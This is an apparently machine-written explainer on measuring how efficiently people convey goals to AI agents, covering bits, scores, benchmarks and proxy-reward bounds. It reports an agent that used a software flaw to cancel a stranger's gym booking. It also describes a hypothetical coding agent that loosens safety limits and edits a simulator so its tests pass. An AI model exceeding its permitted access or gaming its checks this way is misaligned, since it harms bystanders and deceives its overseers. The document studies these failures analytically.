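# Measuring how efficiently people can communicate goals to autonomous agents under limited communication

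## The problem of telling a delegate what you want

People have long handed tasks to employees, lawyers and friends. They now also hand them to AI agents, programs that use a large language model to take actions such as browsing websites, filling in forms and paying for things. In both cases, the person giving the task says only part of what they want, and the receiver has to work out the rest from what it already knows. Measuring how efficiently people communicate goals means measuring how much they must say, and in what form, before the receiver acts as they would want.

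*Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) describes a traveller who tells an AI agent to buy the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington, D.C. The agent follows the instruction exactly and picks an itinerary with an extremely long layover. The traveller never mentioned layovers but would not have chosen that ticket, and if the fare is non-refundable, they lose the money. Five more words ("no layover over six hours") would have prevented this, but the traveller would have had to think of them in advance, along with every other drawback a very cheap ticket might have, such as a change of airport in Los Angeles or an arrival at three in the morning.

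In an Australian case from 2026, a bystander bore the consequences. In *When my AI agent hacked my gym, Mythos stopped feeling theoretical*, Bird describes setting up an agent to book popular gym classes, which filled up too fast to book by hand. The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.6, an AI model from Anthropic. It found that the gym's booking software did not properly check what each user was allowed to do, so the agent could reserve classes months before bookings opened and cancel other members' reservations.

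Bird's post describes only what the agent could do to other members, but later reports describe what it did. According to Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026), Bird asked the agent to move him up a waitlist, and it used the flaw to remove a stranger. Engadget's *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system* reproduces the message in which the agent told Bird that it had tried a cancellation on the person in first place, that the cancellation had worked, and that he had therefore moved from fourth to third. Bird asked it to undo this, but according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1642*, the agent replied that it could not restore the other member's place. The details depend on Bird's account, since neither Anthropic nor the maker of the booking software had responded to Engadget's requests for comment.

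The Australian Signals Directorate, the government's cyber-security agency, linked the case to "specification gaming", in which an agent finds a shortcut that technically achieves an objective but conflicts with what the user intended (ASD, 2026). The flight example also fits that description, but the two users left out different kinds of information. Tolerance for layovers varies between travellers, so the agent had no sure way of knowing it. Hardly anyone who asks a gym receptionist about moving up a waitlist thinks to add "without deleting the people ahead of me", because any receptionist already knows that.

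Both errands are ordinary. The Indian Express describes a study of Comet, a web browser with a built-in agent, which covered hundreds of millions of interactions between July and October 2025. Users delegated tasks such as editing documents, searching for products and managing account settings, and 55% of the requests that set the agent to work were for personal use. These users were early adopters, so the figures are weak evidence about the wider public, but they do show that the first tasks people delegate are small ones that they don't want to spend long explaining.

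### The parts of the problem

The *principal* is the person whose goal counts, such as the traveller or Bird. The *delegate* is the human or AI system that acts on the principal's behalf. Economists usually call the delegate the agent, but that word now also means a kind of software, and a delegate can be a person.

The *message* is everything the principal conveys about the goal for this task. It may be text, examples, choices between options, or answers to the delegate's questions. The request for the cheapest flight is a message. A list of the traveller's last ten bookings would also be one if the traveller supplied it for this purpose.

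A *communication budget* is a limit on the message, which an experimenter can set in bits, words, questions or minutes. Outside the laboratory, the limit is mostly how long a person is willing to spend explaining. Someone who needs forty minutes to explain a booking they could make themselves in ten has no reason to delegate it.

*Shared background* is what the delegate can assume about the principal and the task before any message arrives. For the flight, it includes that people prefer to pay less and that most dislike spending a night in an airport. A short message from a manager can work very well with an assistant of ten years and fail completely with a temp. A finding that "twenty words were enough" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what the delegate knew beforehand.

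*Hidden information* is any fact or preference that one side has and the other cannot observe. Both sides have some. The traveller knows about their own bad back, and the agent, having searched the fares, might know that the cheapest one involves a nineteen-hour wait. The traveller would have mentioned the wait if they had known about it when writing the message. Giving instructions is difficult partly because the principal has to guess which of their preferences will be relevant to the delegate's options.

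An *underspecified task* is one whose instruction leaves out something the delegate needs to do it as the principal wants. Almost every everyday request is underspecified if only its words are considered. Shared background usually supplies the missing information, so people notice that it is missing only when shared background fails to supply it.

### Three causes of a bad result

The traveller could end up with a bad ticket for three reasons. The first is an unconveyed goal, where the traveller did not get across that they wanted to avoid long layovers. The second is a lack of ability, where the traveller said "no long layovers" but the delegate misread the timetable. The third is a conflicting motive, where a travel agent understands the request and could meet it, but sells the ticket that pays a commission instead.

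Ellis and Huang name the same three sources of trouble for AI agents. The agent's objective may differ from the person's, the agent may have technical limits such as faulty inference or hallucination (inventing facts), or the person may be unable to say fully what they want. They consider the last the main one in their own experiment, where AI agents chose between lotteries on people's behalf.

Each cause needs its own remedy. A clearer message doesn't change the incentive created by the commission, while an honest delegate who doesn't know about the bad back needs that information, which a bonus for good service won't provide.

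Economists have studied delegation since the 1970s as the principal-agent problem, mostly focusing on conflicting motives. In a standard toy example, an owner hires a salesperson to win a contract. The chance of success is 0.8 if the salesperson works hard and 0.5 otherwise. Hard work costs the salesperson the equivalent of $30, and the owner can see only whether the contract is won. The owner offers a bonus *b* for success. The salesperson will work hard only if 0.8*b* − 30 is at least 0.5*b*, so the bonus must be at least $100. With a $100 bonus, no base salary and no fines for failure, the owner pays $80 on average for effort that cost the salesperson $30. The other $50 is an agency rent, which the owner pays because they cannot observe effort.

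The owner in this story has no trouble explaining the goal, because the salesperson knows from the first day that the owner wants the contract. If we replace the salesperson with a delegate that has no interests of its own, the bonus stops mattering and the content of the message determines the result. Classical models mostly assume that the hired party holds the hidden information, such as their own effort or costs, but in the flight example the principal holds the decisive fact. Ellis and Huang call this a new form of the principal-agent problem, since the two parties can end up at odds even when the AI agent has no preferences of its own.

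Real cases can be hard to classify, as the gym example shows. Bird never ruled out cancelling other people's places, which suggests an unconveyed goal. But the agent's message about the cancellation also pointed out that the software ran no authorisation checks on such cancellations. When Bird later told it to write to the software's support staff, its email compared the faulty functions with the ones that enforced authorisation correctly. The agent therefore had the information it needed to recognise that the cancellation was out of bounds, and a longer request might have added nothing it lacked. This counts against a pure failure of communication but doesn't prove a conflicting motive. A system can produce the right judgement when asked and fail to apply it in the middle of a task, which is closer to a lack of ability. Under all three explanations a stranger loses their place in the class,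 so only controlled comparisons that change one factor at a time can distinguish them.

### Bits, entropy and mutual information

Measuring how much a message conveys requires a unit that does not depend on whether the principal writes, points or answers questions. Information theory, which Claude Shannon founded in 1948, provides one.

A *bit* is the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If the only options are a window or an aisle seat, and the delegate considers them equally likely, then "window" conveys one bit. More generally, learning something that had probability *p* provides log₂(1/*p*) bits. Identifying one flight among eight equally likely ones takes three bits, because three yes-or-no questions that each halve the list leave one flight.

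*Entropy* is the average number of bits one gains by learning the answer, and so a measure of how uncertain one was before. For a variable *X* it is

H(*X*) = Σ *p*(*x*) · log₂(1/*p*(*x*)),

where the sum runs over the possible values. Take the question of whether the traveller would accept an overnight layover, and suppose the delegate knows that nine travellers in ten would refuse. A refusal is then hardly news: it conveys log₂(1/0.9), or about 0.15 bits. An acceptance is a surprise worth log₂(10), about 3.32 bits. Weighting each by its probability gives 0.9 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 3.32, or about 0.47 bits. A delegate with no idea either way would face a full bit of entropy on the same question. What the delegate knows about travellers in general has removed about half of what this traveller would otherwise have to convey, which is shared background expressed as a number.

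*Mutual information* is the number of bits that knowing one variable tells about another, on average. Between a goal *G* and a message *M* it is the entropy of the goal before the message minus the average entropy left afterwards:

I(*G*; *M*) = H(*G*) − H(*G* | *M*).

Suppose a traveller wants either the lowest fare or a flexible ticket, and either minds long layovers or does not. That makes four possible goals, and if all are equally likely, the entropy is two bits. The traveller truthfully writes "cheapest" or "flexible" but doesn't mention layovers. Either word leaves two equally likely goals, which is one bit of uncertainty, so the mutual information is 2 − 1 = 1 bit. Writing "cheapest" five times would make the message longer without changing the mutual information, so word count alone is a poor measure of communication.

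Mutual information measures how much an ideal reader could learn from the message, and an actual delegate may learn less. It also doesn't measure how much that information matters. A bit about layovers, which may spare the traveller a night in an airport, counts the same as a bit about the meal, which changes very little.

### Instruction as a research subject

In AI research, this subject is part of a broader framework from *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020), a survey of technical work that might lower the risk of human extinction from AI. Critch and Krueger treat the relation between people and AI systems as delegation, which they argue depends on three human capabilities. *Comprehension* is the ability to understand how a system works and what it will do. *Instruction* is the ability to tell the system what it should do. *Control*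 is the ability to keep or regain command of a situation when the other two fail, for instance by shutting the system down.

Bird failed at all three: he did not foresee that the agent would try a cancellation, his request did not rule it out, and by the time he objected, nobody could reverse it through the agent. Communication efficiency is a measure of instruction, but it also depends on comprehension, because a principal who can predict how a delegate will read a request knows what they can safely leave out.

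Critch and Krueger define instruction broadly to include typed commands, program code, recorded data about human history, and live interaction during training or use. They say that to instruct well, a person must get information to flow to the system, know which information to put into which channel, and make sure that it affects the system's behaviour as needed. Mutual information measures the flow but not whether the delegate then acts on what it received, so any full measure must also take behaviour into account.

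They also distinguish one person delegating to one system from cases with several people or systems, and warn that looking only at the one-to-one case can mislead. In the gym example, a measure based only on whether the delegate served its principal counts the cancellation as a failure because it alarmed Bird. The same act would have counted as a success if the principal had been more ruthless.

*Challenges in Human-Agent Communication* (Bansal, Vaughan and colleagues, 2024) lists twelve challenges. Five concern what an agent must convey to its user, three concern what the user must convey to the agent, and four apply to communication in general. The user needs to convey goals, preferences, constraints and feedback. In the flight example, the goal is to be in Washington by a certain day. Low fares and short journeys are preferences, "no overnight layover" is a constraint, and "not that airline"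 is feedback on a first proposal. The traveller conveyed a goal and one preference but no constraints, and the agent bought the ticket before the traveller could give feedback.

Bansal and colleagues build on the idea of *common ground*, the mutual knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that two speakers need in order to communicate. The psychologists Clark and Brennan developed the idea for conversation between people. One person presents something, and the other shows, often with a nod, that they have understood it. This takes both people more effort when they communicate through a computer. For AI agents, Bansal and colleagues use the term in a narrower, operational sense, without suggesting that agents understand as humans do.

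An agent may misunderstand or ignore a stated goal, so the user also needs some way to check whether the agent is following it. For example, an agent assigned to fix a bug may miss the requirement that the repaired program stay compatible with older versions. The user may discover this only on reading the finished code, when correcting the mistake takes more work than clarifying the requirement earlier would have.

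The twelve challenges come from the researchers' experience of building agents and from earlier work on how people and machines cooperate. The researchers do not present the list as complete. It covers what a principal may need to communicate, but does not quantify how much effort each item takes to convey or how much it improves the delegate's performance.

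## Defining success, cost and an efficiency score

An experimenter can measure how efficiently a principal instructs a delegate by repeating one kind of task under several communication budgets and recording how well the delegate does under each. The traveller might get no words in one condition, and five, twenty and a hundred in others. The experimenter can then plot the average result against the budget and take most of the measures below from that curve.

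### The result-against-budget curve

The curve starts at the *floor*, the result the delegate achieves with no message. The floor is usually above blind guessing, because a delegate that knows what travellers in general like will sometimes book the right flight anyway. The *ceiling* is the best result a delegate could achieve if it knew the goal fully. It can be lower than a perfect score, for example when the ideal flight has sold out. The *share of achievable gain* locates a result between the two:

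share = (result − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

With a floor of 40%, a ceiling of 90% and a result of 60%, the share is 20/50, or 0.4. A negative share means the message made the result worse. If the floor and ceiling are nearly equal, a message can barely improve the result, and small measurement errors change the share a lot.

All messages in a single test have the same floor and ceiling, so converting results into shares doesn't change their ranking. The conversion helps when comparing different tasks or delegates, because a result of 80% is a large improvement over a floor of 20% but a small one over a floor of 78%.

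Economists already use the same formula to judge theories. *Measuring the Completeness of Theories* (Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2019) points out that 55% accuracy would be strikingly good for predicting whether a stock will rise but terrible for predicting the movement of the Earth. The paper therefore divides a theory's improvement over a naive rule by the largest improvement the available information allows, and calls the ratio *completeness*. A leading theory of how people value lotteries was 95% complete, although its raw prediction error looked large. The best model tested of how people imitate random sequences was only 24% complete.

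A second measure is the smallest budget at which the result reaches a chosen threshold, such as a share of 0.8. This is closer to what a busy principal wants to know, but the choice of threshold can decide which method wins. Suppose a checklist reaches a share of 0.5 after ten words but never exceeds 0.6, while free text needs thirty words to reach 0.5 and forty to reach 0.9. The checklist wins at a threshold of 0.5, but free text wins at 0.8 because the checklist never reaches it.

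The lottery experiment by Ellis and Huang provides data points for such a curve. Each of 267 people made 13 choices between pairs of lotteries, wrote a prompt describing their preferences, and then made 13 new choices, which AI agents tried to predict. An agent given no information about the person agreed with 65% of the new choices, which is the floor. Agreement rose to 68% when the agent saw two of the person's earlier choices on easy questions, and to 74% when it saw all 13. With the written prompt, agreement was 71%, and two choices on harder questions were enough to equal it. This threshold budget of about two hard choices serves as an exchange rate between the two kinds of message.

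### Eight possible goals

For example, eight flights are on sale and the traveller wants exactly one of them. The delegate considers all eight equally likely, and the payoff is 1 for booking the right flight and 0 for any other. With no message, the delegate guesses and succeeds with probability 1/8, so the floor is 0.125 and the ceiling is 1.

Suppose the two have agreed in advance on an ideal code, in which each bit halves the list. One bit leaves four candidates, which gives a success rate of 1/4 and a share of (0.25 − 0.125)/0.875, or 0.14.

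Suppose only the shared background changes. The delegate now knows this traveller well and gives one flight a probability of 65% and each of the other seven 5%. The entropy falls from 3 bits to 0.65 × log₂(1/0.65) + 7 × 0.05 × log₂(20), or about 1.9 bits. The floor rises to 0.65, because a delegate that receives no message books the most likely flight. With one bit, the traveller can send one of two signals, so the delegate can choose between at most two bookings, and the best pair covers 65% + 5% = 70% of cases. Two bits allow four bookings, and three bits allow all eight.

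| Message | Success, equal odds | Success, one favourite | Share of achievable gain (both cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 bits | 0.125 | 0.65 | 0 |
| 1 bit | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.14 |
| 2 bits | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.43 |
| 3 bits | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The shares are identical in the two cases, although the success rates are far apart. A principal who accepts 70% success needs one bit with the well-informed delegate and three with the other. The share alone doesn't show how much the shared background already contributed to success, so a report of the share should always give the floor as well.

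The drop in entropy helps if the budget limits the average message length. The traveller can then use one bit for the favourite flight and three or four for each of the others, which averages 2.0 bits, close to the theoretical minimum of 1.9. If the budget instead limits the length of every message, certainty still requires three bits, because two bits can distinguish only four flights.

Each extra bit in this example is worth more than the one before, whereas each extra choice in the lottery experiment added less. The difference comes from the payoff. Narrowing eight flights to two is worth nothing if the delegate books the wrong one, but a rough idea of someone's taste for risk is enough to settle many lottery choices. If the traveller got partial credit for a nearly right flight, the first bits would be worth more.

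### Match rate, payoff lost and task completion

So far "the result" has meant getting the right answer. Ellis and Huang measure this with the *match rate*, the fraction of decisions in which the delegate chooses what the principal chose. It requires no assumptions about how much the principal values each option, but it treats all mismatches as equally bad.

*Payoff lost* is the value of the principal's preferred option minus the value of the one the delegate picked. For example, two delegates might each make ten bookings. One matches the traveller's choice nine times and then buys a useless $900 ticket. The other matches only six times, but each of its four misses is a flight worth $20 less than the best. The first delegate has the better match rate, 90% against 60%, but it loses the traveller $900, while the second loses $80. The two measures disagree whenever the method that makes fewer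 mistakes loses more in total.

*The Confidence Game* (2026), a study of AI agents that report to a user who then decides whether to delegate, tested how well the agents predicted the user's response. A prediction counted as a hit if it fell within 0.10 of the truth. In one type of test, the agents' hit rate was 67%, but giving the same answer every time would have scored 73%. The researchers preferred a measure based on payoffs because some misses did not reduce the payoff, while others determined what the agent reported. That measure requires someone to put a value on every option. Average winnings are an obvious choice for lotteries, but a cautious person may sensibly prefer a safer lottery with a lower average.

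*Task completion* measures only whether the job got done. *AutomationBench* (2026), a test of AI agents on office software, checks the final state of each application, such as the folder of sent mail, and not the steps the agent took. An agent that updates a customer record five times scores the same as one that updates it once, though its run costs more. This works well when the checks cover everything the principal cares about. The agent that removed a stranger to move Bird up the gym's waitlist would have passed a check that Bird had moved up, and only a check on the other members' places would have caught the problem. Similarly, both the good flight itinerary and the terrible one would pass a check that a ticket to Washington exists. Two methods can therefore get the same completion score even when only one of them conveys the principal's preferences.

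### Bits, words, questions and time

The unit of cost can also change the ranking. A choice between two lotteries conveys at most one bit, so the two hard choices that equalled a written prompt conveyed at most two. The average prompt in Ellis and Huang's experiment had 239 characters, which even at one bit per character is more than a hundred times as much information. The gap in effort must be far smaller, since a person has to read and weigh two lotteries before choosing, and somebody has to devise informative questions.

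Length is also a poor measure of effort when software does the writing. Ellis and Huang had an AI model write a preference description from each person's 13 choices. These descriptions averaged 1,546 characters and reached a match rate of 73%. They added about 5 points to the floor per 1,000 characters, compared with 25 for the prompts that people wrote themselves, but people didn't have to type any of the descriptions. A principal who dislikes writing might prefer 13 clicks, while a delegate with a strict limit on input length would do better with the short prompt.

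Counting questions has a similar weakness. "Aisle or window?" and "Tell me about your worst flight" each count as one question, though the second usually takes longer to answer. A text conversation can also use fewer words but more turns. Gong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Communication-Efficient Social Intelligence in Language Agents*, trained a language model to pursue social goals in fewer words. It averaged 281 tokens (word fragments) per conversation, down from 300 before training, but the number of turns rose from 13.1 to 14.2. They also point out that a terse request can lead to a round of clarification, so an experimenter should measure the whole exchange, not just the first message.

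When the principal is a person, time is often the most meaningful unit of cost. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) gave a language model the transcripts of two-hour interviews with 1,052 Americans and asked it to answer a large social survey as each of them would. The model predicted people's answers 85% as accurately as they reproduced their own answers two weeks later. When the researchers randomly deleted 80% of the transcript, the equivalent of 96 minutes, the figure was still 79%. It was 71% when the model had only each person's age, gender, race and political ideology. So about 24 minutes of interview added eight points, and the other 96 minutes added six more. An interview planned to last 24 minutes might do better than the randomly shortened transcripts, because the interviewer could ask the most useful questions first.

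Monetary cost is a separate measure from token use. *Token Reduction Is Not Cost Reduction* (2026), which covers coding agents, warns that apparent savings can arise because a run failed early and so used few tokens. It recommends reporting success, the actual bill, the number of turns and the cost per successful run together.

### Why a simple ratio misleads

An efficiency score that divides the gain in success by cost can rank a vague message above one that guarantees success. In the example of eight equally likely flights, suppose that a single vague word raises the chance of success from 0.125 to 0.15, a gain of 0.025 per word. A forty-word explanation that guarantees the right flight gains 0.875, or about 0.022 per word. The vague word scores higher, even though a traveller who relies on it gets the wrong flight 85% of the time.

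A ratio would be a fair guide if gains added up, so that forty separate attempts with one vague word each were as good as one explanation. Gains can add up this way when a principal spreads a fixed number of words over many small, independent errands, but not within a single booking.

*Can Agents Read the Room?* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, June 2026) shows the problem with real data. In this benchmark, AI models played characters in 240 scenes based on the television series *Friends*, with pictures of the characters' faces and postures. One task was to notice how the other characters were reacting and adjust. The paper defines communication efficiency as the task score per 1,000 characters of text in public messages. These messages pass between characters rather than from a principal to a delegate, but the arithmetic is the same. The table gives the results for this task when the models first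 described the pictures in words. Dividing the score by the efficiency gives the message lengths.

| Model | Task score (0–100) | Characters per role, approx. | Score per 1,000 characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 56.28 | 1,110 | 50.81 |
| InternVL3.5 | 31.32 | 1,120 | 28.04 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 47.35 | 1,310 | 36.01 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 61.71 | 1,430 | 43.03 |
| GPT-5.4 | 31.37 | 1,780 | 17.62 |
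| GLM-4.6V | 47.39 | 1,990 | 23.85 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 71.75 | 3,080 | 23.30 |

InternVL3.5 has a better ratio than Claude Sonnet 4.6, even though it scored less than half as high. Plotting score against length shows that Qwen3.5-27B scored 25 points more than InternVL3.5 with slightly shorter messages, so there is no reason to pick InternVL3.5 on these two measures. Claude Sonnet 4.6 is wordy, but no other model reached its score at any length. The models that no other model beats on both measures form a *Pareto frontier*, which here consists of Qwen3.5-27B, Qwen3.5-122B and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Gong and colleagues present their own results this way.

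Wan and colleagues used the ratio mainly to check whether the models did better with verbal descriptions than with the raw pictures simply because they sent longer messages. The average message length was nearly the same in both conditions, at 1,689 and 1,676 characters, while the efficiency was 31.81 and 20.71. The ratio can't mislead when message lengths are equal, but in that case the plain scores (49.63 and 31.25) show the same advantage for verbal descriptions.

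The ratio of score to tokens also credits messages with points the team would have scored without them. *MASBench* (Chu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measured score per 1,000 tokens in teams of AI agents that each saw part of a situation. In a game about collecting resources, teams running on the model GPT-5-nano scored 50.65 with a memory of what they had seen and no communication. The best communication method raised the score to 60.71 using 2,105 tokens, for an official efficiency of 28.84. Communication added only about 10 points, or about 4.8 per 1,000 tokens. The ratio is undefined for teams that don't communicate, because it would require dividing by zero.

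Subtracting the floor removes that flaw but leaves the bias towards tiny messages. In Chu and colleagues' meeting-scheduling test, two set-ups of very different quality had nearly the same ratio. With the model DeepSeek-v3.2 on the simpler problems, one succeeded 45% of the time with a ratio of 88.77, and the other succeeded 74% of the time with a ratio of 88.10.

A principal who needs a single number can subtract the cost instead of dividing by it. This requires a price, such as what a minute of the traveller's time is worth. For the eight equally likely flights, with any constant price per bit, the best choice is always to send either nothing or all three bits, because a message of one or two bits takes the traveller's time and still leaves the agent to guess. The simple ratio can't identify this choice because it doesn't include a price. When the price is unknown, it is safer to report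 the whole curve.

### Finding the ceiling when people contradict themselves

For a well-defined errand, an experimenter can estimate the ceiling by writing out the goal in full and giving it to a capable delegate. The ceiling is harder to estimate when the goal is a matter of taste, because nobody has a full statement of the goal and the principal may not give the same answer twice.

Agranov and Ortoleva (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, asked 80 students to choose between the same pairs of lotteries several times, with other questions in between. On the four hard pairs, where neither lottery was clearly better, between 39% and 51% of the students changed their answer at least once in three repetitions. On the other six pairs, at most 6% did. This matters for Ellis and Huang's results because they took four of the five hard questions in their first set from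 this experiment, and based most of the hard questions in their second set on those in the first.

These figures allow a rough estimate of the highest match rate a delegate could reach. If a person picks one lottery with probability *q* each time, independently, the chance of at least one switch in three tries is 3*q*(1 − *q*). The average for the four hard pairs is about 46%, which corresponds to a *q* of 0.81. If everyone is that inconsistent, even a delegate that knows each person's tendencies perfectly will match only 81% of choices. If instead some people never switch and the rest choose at random, the random choosers would switch at least once in three tries 75% of the time. They would then make up 61% of the group, and the best possible match rate would be about 70%. Ellis and Huang's agents, using past choices, matched 69% on hard questions, which is about 1 to 12 points below the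 best possible rate, depending on how inconsistency varies between people. This range is approximate because the participants and some of the lotteries differed between the two experiments.

The share of achievable gain depends heavily on the ceiling. With a ceiling of 100%, written prompts in Ellis and Huang's experiment achieved 6/35 of the possible gain, or 0.17, and past choices achieved 0.26. Six of the 13 test questions probed for well-known departures from standard economic theory. If people waver on those as much as on the hard ones, the ceiling for the whole set is at most about 84%, and the shares rise to 0.32 and 0.47. A ceiling can't be lower than what some method can reliably achieve, and a standard economic model fitted to the same choices reached 75%. With a ceiling of 75%, the shares would be 0.6 and 0.9. Past choices do better than written prompts under all three ceilings,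 but the data are compatible both with most of the preference being lost and with almost none of it being lost.

The direct remedy is to ask the same people the same questions again. Park and colleagues did this after two weeks, and people repeated 81.25% of their own survey answers. The model's raw accuracy was 68.85%, and dividing that by 81.25% gives the 85% mentioned earlier. Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Database Report*, built the same check into a public data set of 2,058 people, who spent an average of 2.42 hours answering questions. The last session took about 24 minutes and repeated 88 earlier questions under identical conditions, so researchers can compare any prediction with both random guessing and the person's own consistency.

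However, dividing by consistency doesn't subtract a floor. Random guessing would get 27% on Park and colleagues' survey, and subtracting that floor lowers the share from 0.85 to 0.77. Using the demographic description as the floor lowers it to about 0.48.

How often a person agrees with themselves can underestimate the ceiling on how often a delegate can match their choices. Someone who picks the aisle seat 80% of the time will give the same answer on two occasions with probability 0.8² + 0.2², or 68%, but a delegate that always books the aisle will match 80% of their choices. Repeating each question several times gives a better estimate of the ceiling but tires participants.

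Some contradictions are also intentional. When Agranov and Ortoleva told the students that each question would appear three times in a row, 71% still varied their answers, and most of those said they did so on purpose, often to hedge. With such a person, a match rate counts the delegate as wrong about half the time, though the person may not mind which lottery they get on any one occasion. Payoff lost is a more sensible measure here, because the average winnings on the hard pairs differed by at most 36 cents. On one of the obvious pairs they differed by almost five dollars, and only 1% of the students varied their answers. Agranov and Ortoleva's later overview, *Revealed Preferences for Randomization*, confirms that people vary their answers almost only where no option is clearly better.

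### Rare, costly errors

A reliable delegate and a dangerous one can have the same average payoff. For example, two delegates might each book 100 flights. One picks a ticket that is $15 too expensive every time. The other chooses perfectly 99 times and then buys a non-refundable $1,500 ticket to the wrong city. Both lose an average of $15 per flight, but the second has a far better match rate.

The mix of questions also affects averages. Ellis and Huang's choice-based agents matched 99% of answers on easy questions and about 70% on the others. Only two of the 13 questions were easy. If ten had been easy, the same agents would have averaged about 92% without understanding anyone better. Fudenberg and colleagues likewise found that a theory's completeness changes with the set of cases the experimenter chooses. A test of ordinary trips is weak evidence of what the delegate will do when the cheapest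 fare includes a nineteen-hour layover.

Some benchmarks use stricter scores. *Work Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems for office work, distinguishes pass@k, which requires at least one success in *k* attempts, from pass^k, which requires success in all of them. A delegate with an independent 90% chance of success on each attempt will almost certainly succeed at least once in eight attempts, but has only a 43% chance of succeeding in all eight. Pass^k is the relevant measure for someone who delegates a booking every week. The survey also describes a benchmark in which experts weight each criterion from −10 to 10, so that a harmful act lowers the score.

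No scoring rule can account for an error that never appears in the test. A mistake that occurs once in 100 errands has a 61% chance of not appearing in 50 trials, and it takes about 300 trials to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Experimenters with fewer trials can deliberately include unusual cases, such as a fare with a terrible layover, and report how often the loss is larger than the principal could accept.

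## Calculating the least communication that could suffice

An experiment shows how well particular people did with particular messages, but not whether a better message could have achieved the same result with half the bits. Calculating the minimum number of bits needed puts a limit on how much shorter the message could have been. If no message under 100 bits can reach a given result, a principal who used 120 bits had almost no room to shorten the message, while one who used 10,000 may have had plenty.

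### The fewest bits for a given loss

*Rate-distortion theory*, a branch of information theory that also goes back to Shannon, supplies the general method. The rate is the number of bits, and the distortion is the loss from acting on an imperfect copy of the original. Let *G* be the principal's goal, *A* the delegate's action and *L* the average loss the principal will accept. The minimum is

R(*L*) = min I(*G*; *A*),

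where the minimum runs over every rule, random ones included, that turns goals into actions with an average loss of at most *L*. The message sits between the goal and the action, so it must carry at least as many bits as the action ends up revealing about the goal.

For the eight equally likely flights, let the loss be 1 for a wrong booking and 0 for the right one. The formula then becomes

R(*L*) = 3 − h(*L*) − *L* · log₂7,

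where h(*L*) is the entropy of a yes-or-no question whose answer is "yes" with probability *L*. A traveller who accepts one wrong booking in five needs at least 3 − 0.72 − 0.56, or 1.72 bits. If the delegate already gives one flight a probability of 65% and each of the others 5%, the 3 becomes 1.92 and the minimum falls to 0.63 bits. The delegate's better background knowledge lowers the minimum by exactly the amount by which it lowers the entropy of the goal.

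A traveller who wants a single ticket often can't reach this minimum. For a 50% success rate with equal odds, the formula gives 0.60 bits, but one booking needs two whole bits. In general, principals can approach the minimum only by encoding a long series of bookings together, which nobody does. R(*L*) is therefore a limit that no message can beat, and a short message may do much worse.

The calculation also requires a list of possible goals, their probabilities, and the loss from every action under every goal. Making such a list is feasible for eight flights, but nobody has one for a request like "look after our software".

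### From a true goal to a proxy

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, derive a minimum amount of communication that can be calculated from only a few summary figures. The principal is the designer of an AI system, and the delegate is the system itself, which is very capable. The goal *G* is a *reward function*, which gives every possible outcome a score between −1 and 1. The paper calls this objective consequentialist because the score depends only on the outcome, not on how the delegate brought it about.

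The principal can't write *G* out in full, so they send a message *M* of *k* bits. From it, the delegate constructs a *proxy* Ĝ, a stand-in for the true reward function. The delegate knows how the world works and chooses the *policy*, or complete plan of action, with the highest expected proxy reward. The whole process is a chain:

*G* → *M* → *Ĝ*.

The message in this model includes program code, the human ratings that developers use in training, and any written constitution for the system, as well as the user's prompt.

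The length of the message limits how much the proxy can reflect the goal:

*k* ≥ H(*M*) ≥ I(*M*; *Ĝ*) ≥ I(*G*; *Ĝ*).

A message of *k* bits can take at most 2ᵏ forms, so its entropy is at most *k*. No reader can learn more from a message than its entropy, and processing the message can't add information about the goal (the *data-processing inequality*). If the principal can vary the message's length, the average length can be slightly below the mutual information, because the length then also conveys information. At four million bits, the saving is at most about 23 bits.

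### Two ways to act without a message

Marklund and colleagues separate two things a delegate might do with no message.

An agent could follow an *uninformed policy*, a plan that reflects no knowledge of the world or the goal. For example, a humanoid robot controlled by a random, untrained neural network will fall over and stay down. The best average result that any such plan can achieve is called the *contemporary value*, which is roughly the value of leaving things as they are.

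Alternatively, a capable delegate could maximise an *uninformed reward*, a score unrelated to what the principal wants. A superintelligent robot that maximised a random function of its camera images would rearrange its surroundings to raise its score, and the result might look nothing like the world people know. The best average true reward achievable this way is the *primordial value*. In the cases that interest Marklund and colleagues, it is close to zero and far below the contemporary value, so a skilled delegate with the wrong goal does much worse than an incompetent one.

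They define catastrophe as an average true reward below a safety threshold, which lies between the two baselines. Their example is a coding agent at an electricity company, whose proxy counts power cuts and checks whether the code passes simulation tests. Most power cuts are protective shutdowns triggered by sensors, so the agent loosens the sensors' safety limits. It then edits the simulator so that the tests still pass. The company could rule out either trick once it knew about it, but it can't list every trick beforehand.

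### The lower bound

Theorem 1 gives the minimum information the proxy must contain about the goal if the average result is to reach the threshold *t*:

I(*G*; *Ĝ*) ≥ d(*t*, *b*) / *a*.

The uninformed level *b* is the primordial value plus half the standard deviation of the true reward behind it. The function d is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures in bits how far apart two probabilities are:

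d(*t*, *b*) = *t* · log₂(*t*/*b*) + (1 − *t*) · log₂((1 − *t*)/(1 − *b*)).

This *KL factor* grows as good outcomes become rarer. In representative cases, it is proportional to the number of bits needed to specify one safe outcome.

The remaining quantity, *a*, is the *attainability* of the most attainable outcome. An outcome's attainability is the highest probability with which a delegate that knows the world could bring it about, averaged over all the worlds the delegate might be in. Dividing by *a* makes the bound larger, because a principal who names one safe outcome gains nothing if it turns out to be impossible, and so needs a contingency plan with further safe outcomes. If each has a one-in-ten chance of being possible, the delegate will go through ten on average to find one it can use.

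The proof treats the proxy as a ranking of all outcomes. When the delegate acts, most of the top-ranked outcomes may be unavailable, just as a traveller's favourite flights may have sold out. The delegate can bring about any single outcome with an average probability of at most *a*, so its results must spread over at least 1/*a* outcomes. At best, they are spread evenly over the top 1/*a* outcomes in the ranking, so those outcomes must have an average true reward of at least *t*.

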